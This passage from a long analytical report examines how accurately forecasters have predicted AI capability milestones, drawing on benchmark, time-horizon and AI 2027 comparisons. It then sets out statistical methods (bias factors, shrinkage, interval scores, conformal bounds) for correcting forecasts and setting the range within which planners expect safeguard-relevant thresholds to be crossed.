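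The FrontierMath results also show that the accuracy of a panel's forecasts depends as much on the panel as on the benchmark. AI Digest's respondents, who forecast earlier than Todd and with less information, correctly expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Todd expected a lower score than that even by the end of 2026.

Todd's scorecard is only limited evidence of a consistent bias in forecasts. Of Todd's own five formal forecasts, three fell within the stated range and two predicted progress that was too slow. Revenue could still be below Todd's median forecast of $225 billion at the end of 2026. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The misses on mathematics and programming benchmarks share a cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence of bias.

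A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who placed third among AI Digest's 421 respondents, went out of date even faster. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured time horizon at a 50% success rate was about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up in progress and predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By 5 March, Cotra had raised the year-end forecast to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

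Cotra gave up on the first number, 24 hours, because recent progress was fast enough to pass it well before the end of the forecast period. Going from 12 hours to 24 takes one doubling, and ten months remained. At the recent pace of one doubling every four and a quarter months, 12 hours would become about 60 in that time. The 12-hour estimate was very imprecise, and Cotra didn't take it literally, but the model had also solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's collection at least once. The forecast had not yet resolved, so the revision shows only that a very good forecaster found the original number untenable after seven weeks.

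In the expert panel's eighth wave, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members for new near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon and repeated, for the first time, a question from the summer of 2025. When the time-horizon questions resolve, they will show whether the panel adjusted its forecast pace as Todd did.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

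*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate its own research and reach superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. They gave each prediction a multiplier, where 1 means progress was on schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted. Overall, they estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

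If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, one that the scenario put 24 months away would arrive after 37 months. At 75%, it would arrive after 32. The estimate of the pace depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories gives 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer grouping.

The total also combines errors in opposite directions. The scenario forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Coding time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the graph first published, but that graph contained a plotting error. Their growth was 104% of the pace in a central run of the model as intended. Correcting the error therefore changes the forecast from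 too fast to almost exact on the measure that forecasters now use most.

Another reason not to read 65% as a bias is that, as Todd points out, *AI 2027* described its authors' single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median. Even if their whole distribution was right, events would probably happen later than the scenario described.

By November some observers thought that AI progress was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance was the likely cause of most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's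 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) put this several months ahead of the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that AI's contribution to research was behind it. The two comparisons don't measure quite the same thing, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't determine which is right.

The sharpest claim that forecasters have overestimated AI capabilities came on 21 November in Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compared extrapolated time horizons with data from real research work inside AI companies. Naam converted each model's score on Epoch AI's index of general capability into a METR-style time horizon at 80% success, then divided it by the horizon observed inside the company. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for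 Google. Those from the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times too long. For 1 September, Naam put the extrapolated frontier at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's observed horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that the companies' agents reliably completed tasks of only about 12 and 9 minutes.

The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published three days earlier. The Rundown AI gives its main results, which are the shares of delegated research tasks that agents completed without help:

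| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures support Naam's claim about the level of capability, since agents that fail at half of three-hour tasks are nowhere near completing day-long tasks four times out of five. They give less support to Naam's claim that growth has also been far slower than forecast. If the log-odds of success fall in a straight line with each doubling of task length, the length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. On the same assumption, the length at which the agents succeed 80% of the time barely changed, from about 13 minutes to 16.

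Naam's result therefore depends heavily on the 80% line. That line is right for some thresholds, because a company can't replace its researchers with agents that fail at half their tasks. A cyber attacker who can retry after each failure needs much less reliability, so the fast-moving 50% figure is more relevant for that threshold.

OpenAI's numbers also combine very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned to give agents the tasks they do well, which would exaggerate the progress. They may instead have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of it.

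For Google, Naam relied on the technical summary that accompanied the Gemini 4 Argon model. The longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research end to end, and that people were still involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found a clear acceleration. If Anthropic's models are well ahead, the gap for the industry's best model would be smaller than 33-fold. Naam acknowledges this objection and blames Anthropic for not publishing enough to test it.

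METR now holds a milder version of Naam's view about its own measure. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found continued exponential improvement on some capabilities and weaker performance on work that calls for judgment. In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, and the staff found none of them useful.

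### Which way the errors point

These studies found errors in both directions, so they do not support a general rule that forecasters expect AI advances later than they happen. Forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too low than too high, with SWE-bench Verified as the clear exception. The one company threshold decision that the median forecaster thought unlikely did happen. Forecasts of measured human uplift were much too high in the only trial that tested them, and forecasts of what agents can do unaided in real research work have apparently also been too high.

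Threshold forecasts can err in opposite directions because they involve two steps. A forecaster usually predicts when models will reach some score, then assumes that the score corresponds to the dangerous capability. Models have tended to reach the scores sooner than expected, which made the predicted dates too late. The assumption about what the scores mean has tended to make the dates too early, because models with a given score were less capable in practice than they seemed. These errors can partly cancel, so a forecast can be about right even when both steps were wrong.

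Either error can be the larger one. A forecaster who treated METR's time horizon as if it described real research work at 80% reliability would have overstated it by a factor of 33, or about five doublings, going by Naam's smallest ratio. At four and a quarter months per doubling, the forecast would have put the crossing about 21 months too early, whereas AI Digest's respondents were only five months late on Cybench. In virology the balance was different, since the panel was over five years late on the test, and nobody yet knows when the corresponding laboratory skill will arrive.

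The lesson for a planner depends on which event triggers the safeguards. The planner with nine months of lead time works at a company that decides for itself when its biological threshold has been crossed, based on test results and its reluctance to rule out the capability. The relevant precedents for forecasting that date are the virology test and OpenAI's risk rating, and both suggest that forecasts will be too late. A health ministry that wants to know when novices will succeed in a laboratory would look instead to Active Site's trial, where the forecasts were too high. OpenAI raised its biological rating in the same year that the trial found no significant uplift, so the same panel could have forecast the rating change too late and still overestimated the trial's result.

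The evidence behind each of these signs is thin. There are only three resolved threshold decisions and one uplift trial, and many of the benchmark misses come from a single change of pace in 2024. The evidence is still reason enough for a planner not to apply a correction from one kind of question to another. On the present record, moving a forecast of novices' laboratory success to an earlier date because models had beaten expectations on Cybench would have made the forecast worse.

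## Adjusting a forecast for past bias

Correcting a forecast is simple in principle if the planner has past forecasts of the right kind whose outcomes are known. If AI systems reached past capability thresholds in about 70% of the time a panel predicted, the planner multiplies the panel's next predicted time by 0.7. British transport planners have corrected construction budgets in much the same way for two decades, and enough of their projects have finished to show how well the correction works.

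### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued in *Intuitive Prediction* that people who plan a project think about its parts and neglect how long similar projects took. Any one delay is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be large. Their remedy was to find a class of similar cases and move the forecast towards the average for that class. How far to move it depends on how predictable such cases are. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. If the editor can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough index of skill is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast keeps 60% of the distance from the average, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

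In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells an experience of Kahneman's that shows why the reference class matters. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel expected to need 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall similar teams. About 40% of them had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

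Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure, now called reference class forecasting, for the UK Department for Transport. Planners collect finished projects of one type, work out the distribution of their cost overruns, and add an "uplift" to the new project's budget based on the risk of overrun they will accept. From 172 road projects, Flyvbjerg calculated that a planner should add 15% for an even chance of staying within budget and 32% for an 80% chance. The uplifts for rail were 40% and 57%. The first recorded use was on a proposed Edinburgh tram line in 2004. Its promoters had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants applied the rail uplifts and got £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance.

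*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) provides the best evidence that uplifts work. It covers 39 large British transport projects approved after the method became mandatory. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier review of 50 public projects. Of the 39, 62% finished within budget, against a target of 50%. In the United States, where planners did not use the method, 53% of 68 projects finished within budget, against a target of 70%. The American shortfall is too large to be luck, while chance could produce the British result if the uplifts were exactly right. The comparison with the earlier review has weaknesses, since that review covered a different mix of projects and Park had to leave out cancelled ones. Even with the uplifts, individual projects remained hard to predict, ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over.

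An uplift based on a small reference class can be badly wrong. The original rail figure of 40% came from 46 projects. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) covers 355 rail projects, with a median overrun of 19%. A different mix of projects may explain part of the change, but the road figure barely moved, from 15% to 16%, when that class grew from 172 to 977 projects. According to the update, 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for useful results, but that looks optimistic given its own rail figures.

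*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* describes a Danish railway-signalling project, with a budget of 23.6 billion kroner, that missed its objectives despite using this method. One failure is weak evidence against a method meant to be right only on average. The article's explanation, that the people who produce the corrected estimate have biases of their own, is more worrying.

Flyvbjerg found no improvement in construction cost forecasts over 70 years of data, so a bias measured in old projects was still present in new ones and could be used to adjust their forecasts. AI forecasters have no comparable record. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with little or no relevant history, and the date when AI will cross a capability threshold is a similar question.

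### From five ratios to a correction

Kahneman and Tversky noticed that projects too different to compare by cost may still be comparable by percentage overrun. A planner can compare forecasts about different capability thresholds in the same way, by dividing the time that actually passed by the time forecast. A ratio of 0.5 means that the crossing came in half the predicted time, and a ratio of 2 means that it took twice as long. These errors are equal and opposite, but their ordinary average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the forecaster tends to name dates too early. The average of their logarithms is zero, which corresponds to a factor of 1, or no correction. The bias factor is therefore

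factor = exp(mean of ln(actual time ÷ forecast time)).

Suppose the planner's panel has five resolved forecasts of similar thresholds, with ratios of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.7 (invented for this example). Their logarithms average −0.34, which gives a correction factor of 0.71 and shortens the panel's forecast from 24 months to about 17.

The logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.30, so the standard error of their mean is 0.30 ÷ √5, or 0.13. With five cases, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, so the factor could be anywhere from 0.49 to 1.03, and the corrected forecast anywhere from 12 to 25 months. Because the interval for the factor includes 1, these five cases do not establish that the panel is biased, even though four of its five dates were too late.

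AI Digest's survey about 2025, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, gives a rough real example. If scores rose in a straight line, the ratios for the five benchmark forecasts ranged from about 0.57 for Cybench to 1.27 for SWE-bench Verified. The mean factor is 0.87, but its interval, 0.60 to 1.27, includes 1, so these five cases don't establish a bias either.

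A planner can allow for thin data by moving the factor part of the way back to 1. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. The planner multiplies the average logarithm by a weight

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²/n),

where n is the number of cases, s is the standard deviation of their logarithms, and τ is a guess at how large such biases usually are. If τ is 0.2, meaning that a typical panel is off by about 20% in one direction or the other, then w is 0.69. The factor becomes 0.79 and the forecast 19 months. Twenty-five cases with the same average and spread would raise w to 0.92 and bring the forecast back to about 18 months. The guess at τ matters when data are scarce. Halving it to 0.1 would move the five-case forecast to 21 months.

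This shrinkage and the editor's correction move estimates towards different points. Kahneman and Tversky distrust the individual forecast, so they move it towards the record of the class. A planner with only five cases has to distrust the record as well.

### Choosing and counting the cases

A large reference class doesn't help if its errors run in the wrong direction for the threshold in question. Construction schedules usually have ratios above 1, while forecasts of AI benchmark scores have more often had ratios below 1. The class also has to match the forecaster. Todd's estimate for the leaders of AI companies implies ratios between 1 and 3, although most other forecasters underestimated progress over the same period.

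Because there are precedents on both sides, a planner who wants an early date can find a reference class that supports one. Guidance on construction forecasts is meant to limit this freedom. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) allows a planner to depart from the class result only on strong evidence that the new project differs, and the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that other adjustments may reintroduce optimism. For AI forecasts, it would help to choose the class and write it down before anyone calculates the adjustment factor.

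Unresolved forecasts also belong in the class. If the planner counts only thresholds that models have already crossed, the record will leave out late crossings, and the panel will seem to predict crossings later than they happen. Kahneman's curriculum expert would have made the same mistake if he had left out the teams that never finished. Suppose the panel made a sixth forecast, of 12 months, and 15 months have passed without a crossing. Its ratio is at least 1.25, and including it at that minimum raises the mean factor from 0.71 to 0.78.

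Errors in forecasts from the same period may also share a cause. If five forecasts all gave dates that were too late because progress sped up in 2024, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. With a correlation of ρ between errors, n cases are worth about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.5, five cases are worth about 1.7 independent ones. The interval for the factor then widens to between 0.29 and 1.77, partly because a shared cause makes the record look more consistent than it is.

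| Treatment of the five ratios | Factor | Corrected forecast | Start of work, with 9 months' lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.71 | 17 months | Month 8 |
| Shrunk, independent errors | 0.79 | 19 months | Month 10 |
| Shrunk, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.91 | 22 months | Month 13 |

How heavily to discount a shared cause depends on whether it persists. If the faster pace continues and the panel still assumes the old one, the shared error is the bias the planner wants to remove. If the panel has since accounted for the speed-up, the shared error doesn't help predict the next one.

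### Correcting a forecaster who has already corrected

Todd's record shows how quickly a correction factor can go out of date. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. AI came within three points of that score by September 2026, after about a fifth of the predicted time. A planner who applied the resulting factor of 0.2 to Todd's next forecast would shorten it from 24 months to about five months.

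By the end of 2025, however, Todd had fixed the two mistakes behind such misses, which were assuming too slow a pace and misreading benchmark scores. If those fixes worked, 24 months is already Todd's best estimate, and applying the multiplier adds an error of 19 months. The evidence that they worked is mainly Todd's own report of better accuracy afterwards, so a cautious planner would count only forecasts made since the fixes. That record covers less than a year, so shrinkage would keep the multiplier close to 1.

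The factor of 0.2 would probably have failed even before the repair. Todd also predicted that models would reach a six-hour time horizon, at 80% success, by the end of 2026, and this forecast looked on track in October. If Todd made it in August 2025 with the others, the factor would have moved the date to before the end of 2025. Models did not reach even three hours until April 2026.

Some forecasters revise so often that outsiders struggle to keep up. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, gives new dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Lifland and Kokotajlo had measured progress at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. An outsider who stretched the late-2029 date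 to match that pace would have arrived at a date near the end of 2031, while Kokotajlo was moving his date earlier. Nobody knows yet which date is closer, but the 65% figure came from an older scenario and did not measure the newer forecast's bias.

### Repairing the cause

When somebody can identify the mistake behind a biased forecast, correcting it usually works better than applying a multiplier. Todd's misreading of benchmark scores is an example. Suppose a score has risen from 2% to 4% in a year. A forecaster who expects two more points each year will predict 8% in two years and 16% in six. If the score keeps doubling every year, as it can while it is low, it will reach 8% in one year and 16% in two. The actual times are 0.5 and 0.33 of the predicted ones, so a multiplier learned from the 8% forecast would correct the 16% forecast too little, while reading the scale correctly fixes both.

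A planner can also check a cause of forecast error before the forecast event happens. In 2020, Cotra used the growth of effective compute to forecast that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would arrive around the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to one input. Cotra assumed that better algorithms made training about 30% more efficient each year, but later measurements put the figure near 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led Cotra to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, its date moved from 2043 to 2030. Nobody yet knows whether 2030 is right, but researchers could measure the faulty input decades before the dates Cotra originally forecast.

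Cotra's estimate for that input also shows the risk of adjusting by intuition. Her main source found that the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra judged that progress on the harder problem would be slower and reduced the figure, which made it less accurate.

Construction researchers have found a similar advantage in modelling causes. The British update cites a study of infrastructure in Saudi Arabia in which a model built on four groups of causes predicted costs more accurately than a reference class did. It also cites work on eight car-manufacturing plans, in which combining a reference class with a detailed model worked better than using either alone. A multiplier is still useful when forecasts keep missing in the same direction and nobody knows why.

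Forecasters also correct twice when they repair a mistake and then apply a multiplier for the same mistake. Updating the panel's outdated doubling time already shortens its 24-month forecast to 17 months, the same result as applying the unshrunk factor. Doing both gives 12 months, so work on a nine-month safeguard would have to begin in month 3.

### From short questions to long forecasts

Most resolved AI forecasts cover about a year, partly because leading benchmarks cannot test longer ones. Sarma and colleagues point out that these benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. A correction factor learned from short forecasts applies to long ones only if the error grows in proportion to the time span forecast.

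A wrong starting point shifts every date by the same number of months, rather than in proportion to the forecast's length as an outdated pace does. Suppose a panel correctly assumes one doubling every six months but underestimates today's models by one doubling. All its dates will be six months too late. A threshold forecast for month 12 will be crossed at month 6, a ratio of 0.5, while one forecast for month 48 will be crossed at month 42, a ratio of 0.88. A planner who applied the 0.5 ratio to the later forecast would expect the crossing at month 24, which is 18 months too early. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes part of the apparent shortfall against *AI 2027* to a starting-point error, an overestimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began.

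Longer forecasts also leave more time for politics to affect the outcome. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations on technical questions and have done much worse on political ones. In a 2021 scenario for the following five years, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write out their reasoning and then work as agents, but wrongly predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological networks. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete. Two scenarios that share an author are a small sample. Still, a crossing date four years away depends partly on chip supplies and new laws, and a factor calculated from benchmark scores contains no information about either.

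### Whether to adjust at all

Leaving the panel's forecast unadjusted can be reasonable. A full correction removes the bias but adds the error in the estimate of that bias, so on the logarithmic scale it reduces expected squared error only if the true bias is larger than the standard error of the estimate. In the example, the estimated bias is 0.34. If the cases are independent, the standard error is 0.13 and the correction looks worthwhile. If the cases have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 0.33 and the planner can expect to gain almost nothing from the correction.

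Adjusting forecasts can also change what forecasters predict. Park reports the objection that planners may become more optimistic if they know someone will raise their figures. Members of an AI panel who learn that the planner will multiply their answer by 0.7 have a similar reason to name later dates. If they did, the old ratios would no longer apply to their forecasts.

Leaving a forecast alone amounts to choosing a correction factor of exactly 1, which also needs evidence. Shrinkage answers most of the statistical objection, because it keeps the factor near 1 when cases are few or correlated and lets it move as the record improves. The objection about changed behaviour is harder to answer, though a planner can reduce the problem by collecting the panel's answers before calculating any factor. Planners also cannot assume that forecasters will use the record unprompted, since Kahneman's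 team heard how long similar projects had taken and ignored that information.

At 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo made a reasonable compromise by treating the 75% calculation as one piece of evidence among several and moving the overall forecast by only one month.

Late safeguards do more harm than early ones, which is a reason for a larger safety buffer. Choosing a smaller factor for the same reason would count it twice. The planner with the 24-month forecast should first ask the panel what pace it assumed. If the pace is out of date, correcting it changes the forecast to 17 months, with no multiplier. If the panel has already updated its pace, the five old ratios no longer apply to its forecasts and the 24 months stands. If nobody can explain the past errors, a forecast between 19 and 22 months is defensible,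 and the planner should record the original 24 beside it so that both can be scored later.

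## Setting the width of the forecast range

Correcting a forecast for bias moves its centre, but the crossing will still come earlier or later than the corrected date. A planner who expects a crossing in month 17 needs to know how likely it is to come as early as month 8. Forecasters can express this uncertainty as a range with a probability. An 80% range, for example, usually leaves a 10% chance that the crossing comes before the range and a 10% chance that it comes after.

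### Coverage and the interval score

The basic check on such ranges is their *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. If a forecaster's 80% ranges contain only half the outcomes, the forecaster is overconfident and the ranges are too narrow. The check needs many cases. Over 20 independent forecasts, well-calibrated 80% ranges will contain 13 to 19 outcomes about 96% of the time, so a count of 13 is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

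Forecast ranges can have good coverage on average and still be unreliable in some cases. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) tested several models on past birth rates. One model's 95% ranges contained every observation in 57% of populations, but in 6% of populations they contained fewer than 80% of observations. Another model's 80% ranges contained only about 63% of outcomes in the last five forecast years for countries with moderately low fertility. Similarly, coverage measured on one-year benchmark forecasts may not hold for a biological threshold three years away.

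Coverage also rewards vagueness. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, point out that a forecaster whose range always runs from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage. They therefore use the interval score, which Winkler proposed in 1972. For a range from l to u that should miss with probability α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearer end, if it falls outside),

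and lower is better. Suppose one panel gives a 90% range of 20 to 28 months and another gives 10 to 40. If the crossing comes in month 22, the first scores 8 and the second 30. If it comes in month 18, the first panel has missed by two months and scores 8 + 20 × 2 = 48, while the second still scores 30.

The factor 2/α makes honesty the best strategy. Moving the early end of a 90% range one month earlier always adds one point to the penalty, and it removes 20 points if the crossing comes earlier still. The move lowers the expected penalty only while the chance of such a crossing is above 5%, the share that an honest 90% range leaves on that side. Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms before scoring because their questions involve quantities of very different sizes. For crossing dates, this means that predicting 6 months instead of 12 counts as the same size of error as predicting 24 instead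 of 48.

### The record of AI forecasts

The probability that participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave to what later happened is a measure related to coverage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average of 9.7% to the outcomes of four questions on AI progress, and domain experts gave 24.6%. The question most like a threshold forecast was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that level in July 2025, an outcome given 2.3% by superforecasters and 8.6% by experts. That date was just too early to fall within the superforecasters' 95% range, and it was also too early for the experts' 80% range. All four questions depended on the same advance in language models, so their outcomes are closer to a single surprise than to four independent ones.

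Three of the five formal forecasts fell within Todd's stated ranges, but two of those three concern the end of 2026 and had not resolved when Todd counted them in October. Of the three forecasts that had resolved by then, only one fell within its range.

Whether two misses in five is a bad result depends on the probability the ranges were meant to cover. Todd made the forecasts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks its members for 25th and 75th percentiles, as Murphy and colleagues explain. Such a range should miss half the time, so two misses in five would be normal. If Todd had been giving 90% ranges, the chance of two or more misses would have been only 8%. The size of the FrontierMath miss is more worrying than the number of misses, since the score in September was almost three times Todd's median for the end of the year. Coverage counts that as one miss, just as it would count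 a score one point above the range.

Cotra's January forecast gave a range of 15 to 40 hours for the time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance on each side. A range like this should miss 40% of the time. By March, Cotra was predicting 100 hours or more. If the January forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave that result less than a 1% chance. The actual horizon is not yet known, and the forecast may be hard to score. A measured horizon of 50 hours would fall outside the range, but ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the true horizon could be 22 hours, well inside the range.

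A planner could ask an AI model for the range instead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Setting ranges of the right width seems to be a separate skill. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 somewhat older models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions drawn from the news. The best model's ranges contained 79% of outcomes, and the worst model's contained 62%.

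### Agreement within a panel

The spread of a panel's answers shows how closely the forecasters agree, so it should not be used as a forecast range. Forecasters revised their predictions after the Active Site trial, when they had seen the same result and each other's views. Their median for a repeat in 2026 was 7%, and Parry and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. The original group had about 77 people, and in a repeat of the same size, only a result of exactly five successes would fall inside that band. Even if the true rate is 7%, that would happen only about 18% of the time.

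A usable range has to combine each member's own uncertainty with the disagreement between members. Murphy and colleagues found that these contributed 49% and 51% of the total variation. If "variation" here means variance, the pooled range is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical member's own. Averaging the members' lower and upper ends loses that extra width.

Some ranges also depend on a condition that readers may overlook. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, assuming they would, the expert gave a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore about 20%, and the late end of the range has no date because they may not agree before 2100.

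### Setting the width from past errors

A planner with a record of past forecasts can set the width without asking anybody how confident they feel. The logarithms of the panel's five invented ratios have a mean m of −0.34 and a standard deviation s of 0.30. If they follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the next crossing is

24 × exp(m ± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5)),

or about 7 to 42 months. The 1 under the root stands for the scatter of a single crossing, and the 1/5 for the uncertainty in the mean. The range of 12 to 25 months in the last section contained only the second of these, because it described the average error. A planner who used it as the range for the next crossing would be badly overconfident.

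The usual multiplier of 1.96 is correct only when the spread is known, and five cases leave it very uncertain. Using 1.96 and ignoring the uncertainty in the mean gives a range of 10 to 31 months, which would contain the crossing about 85% of the time instead of 95%.

*Conformal prediction* does not assume a bell curve. Its simplest version uses the largest past early miss, which is the smallest past ratio, as a bound. Suppose there are n past ratios, and the next one is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1. It will then be the smallest with probability 1/(n + 1), so the bound holds with probability n/(n + 1). Nine comparable cases give 90% coverage, 19 give 95%, and 99 give 99%. The planner has five cases with a smallest ratio of 0.5, so the bound is month 12 and its coverage is five in six, or 83%.

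Unresolved forecasts can count towards n. The panel's sixth forecast was 12 months, and no crossing had occurred after 15 months, so its ratio is certain to exceed 0.5. Including it leaves the bound at month 12 and raises the coverage to six in seven.

These percentages are averages over many possible sets of past cases, and a particular set can give lower coverage. About one in seven planners with nine past cases would get a bound whose true coverage was below 80%.

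Conformal prediction assumes that past and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their errors would be just as likely in any other order. This assumption fails if AI progress speeds up between the old cases and the new one, or if the panel changes its method, for example by updating its assumed pace. Mixing benchmark scores with laboratory uplift also breaks the assumption.

If past errors share a cause, the range doesn't need to be wider as long as that cause also affects the next crossing. But if the five past errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the next crossing doesn't share their cause, the parametric range widens from 7–42 months to 4–76 months. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) recommends evaluating ranges with a rule such as the interval score when exchangeability fails.

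### The early tail

For safeguards, the early end of the range matters far more than the late end. If the crossing comes in month 70 instead of month 42, the safeguards are only ready longer before they are needed, but if it comes in month 7, a planner who needs nine months to prepare them will not have finished. The table shows early dates from the five ratios, with the number of comparable cases a conformal bound would need to support the same probability.

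| Chance of an earlier crossing | Date from the bell-curve method | Cases needed without the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | Month 12 | 5 |
| 10% | Month 10 | 9 |
| 5% | Month 8 or 9 | 19 |
| 2.5% | Month 7 | 39 |
| 1% | Month 5 | 99 |

The two methods agree at month 12, where there are data. Every earlier date in the table depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and five cases are too few to test that assumption. Treating the spread as known, for instance, would move the 1% date from month 5 to month 8.

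One more resolved forecast could change the range substantially. Todd's long-range FrontierMath forecast had a ratio of about 0.2. If the panel's next resolved forecast had the same ratio, the conformal bound would fall from month 12 to month 5, and the 95% range would widen from 7–42 months to about 3–70.

Real threshold forecasts are scarcer than the invented ones. Epoch AI scored three questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, but they asked for yes-or-no probabilities instead of dates. Even three comparable date forecasts would support a bound with only 75% coverage. Benchmark forecasts could supply more cases, but only if their errors resemble those of threshold forecasts, and the record so far suggests they often don't.

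Organisers can ask about the tail directly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's lowest percentile is the 25th, so anyone who wants a 5% date from its answers has to guess the shape of the distribution below that point. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains how to score a single percentile. If a forecaster gives a date with a 10% chance that the crossing comes earlier, the organiser could deduct nine points for each month the crossing comes before that date and one point for each month it comes after. Organisers who prefer full ranges can record the early penalty separately, since *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Biological Models* (2025) splits the interval score into width and a penalty on each side.

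### What a wider range cannot repair

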